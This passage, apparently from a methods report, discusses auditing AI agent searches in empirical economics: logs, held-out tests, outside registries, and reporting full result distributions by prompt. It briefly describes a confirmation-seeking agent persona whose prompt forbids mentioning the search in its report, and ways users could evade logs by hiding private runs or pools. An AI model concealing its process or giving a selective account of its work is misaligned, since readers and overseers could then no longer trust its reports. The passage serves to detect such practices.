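A complete log lets readers count the runs a report leaves out. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines such a log with a test on data the agents did not use in their search. Its example is forecast combination, which merges several forecasts into one. Independent agent searches found methods that improved on the benchmarks from an earlier study, and the held-out data helped separate robust improvements from those that appeared only in the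 original sample.

Testing on held-out data can expose results that arose by chance, but not the practice of choosing between valid measures to get a desired result. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, a user who wanted to find a rise in trading volume could have measured it in dollars rather than shares, and a random half of the trading days held back from the search would very probably have confirmed the rise. For choices like this, readers need to see the results for both measures.

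Holding back half the rows also makes an estimate's standard error about 1.4 times as large. The held-out half gives a valid test only once, because a user who tests ten specifications on it and reports the best is selecting results again.

A log's main weakness is that the user may control it. Someone could try 50 runs on a private account, then start an official log and run only the specification they liked best. An outside registry or the model provider could record each run as it starts, before anyone knows the result. This would be much harder to evade if the registry also controlled access to the data. It could release a confidential dataset only through a system that records every run, but it can't do this for the soccer file, which anyone can download.

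### Auditing and publishing the whole set

With a trustworthy log, an auditor can examine the whole set of runs as well as each one. It can check that the number of runs matches the plan, that the team retried failed runs for the reasons it gave, and that the same verdict rule applied throughout. It can also check where the reported estimate ranks among the runs. A run chosen without regard to its result has a 10% chance of being the most favourable of ten, so reporting the most favourable run once is only weak evidence of selective reporting. If the same team did so in three separate projects of ten runs each, the evidence would be stronger, because a team that ignored results when choosing would have a 0.1% chance of doing this.

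Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. This would expose the strong confirmation-seeking persona, whose prompt forbids any mention of the search in the report. But readers could not tell from a neutral prompt whether a user had sent it a hundred times, so the prompts are useful mainly when published with the number of runs each one produced.

The other main recommendation is to report the whole distribution of results. A reader who learns that two of ten valid runs support a claim can't mistake those two for the typical answer. But a user can also shape the distribution by choosing which analysts to include. Suppose 15% of neutral runs and 65% of confirmation-seeking runs support a claim. If the pool has equal numbers of each, 40% of all runs support the claim. If it has three times as many confirmation-seeking runs as neutral ones, 52.5%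 do. The report should therefore show results separately for each prompt and model, with the neutral prompt's results as the main ones.

Even a full distribution of results can be selectively reported. A user could generate five pools of runs with different prompts or models, then publish every run from the most favourable pool and omit the other four. Detecting the omission would require a record outside the user's control.
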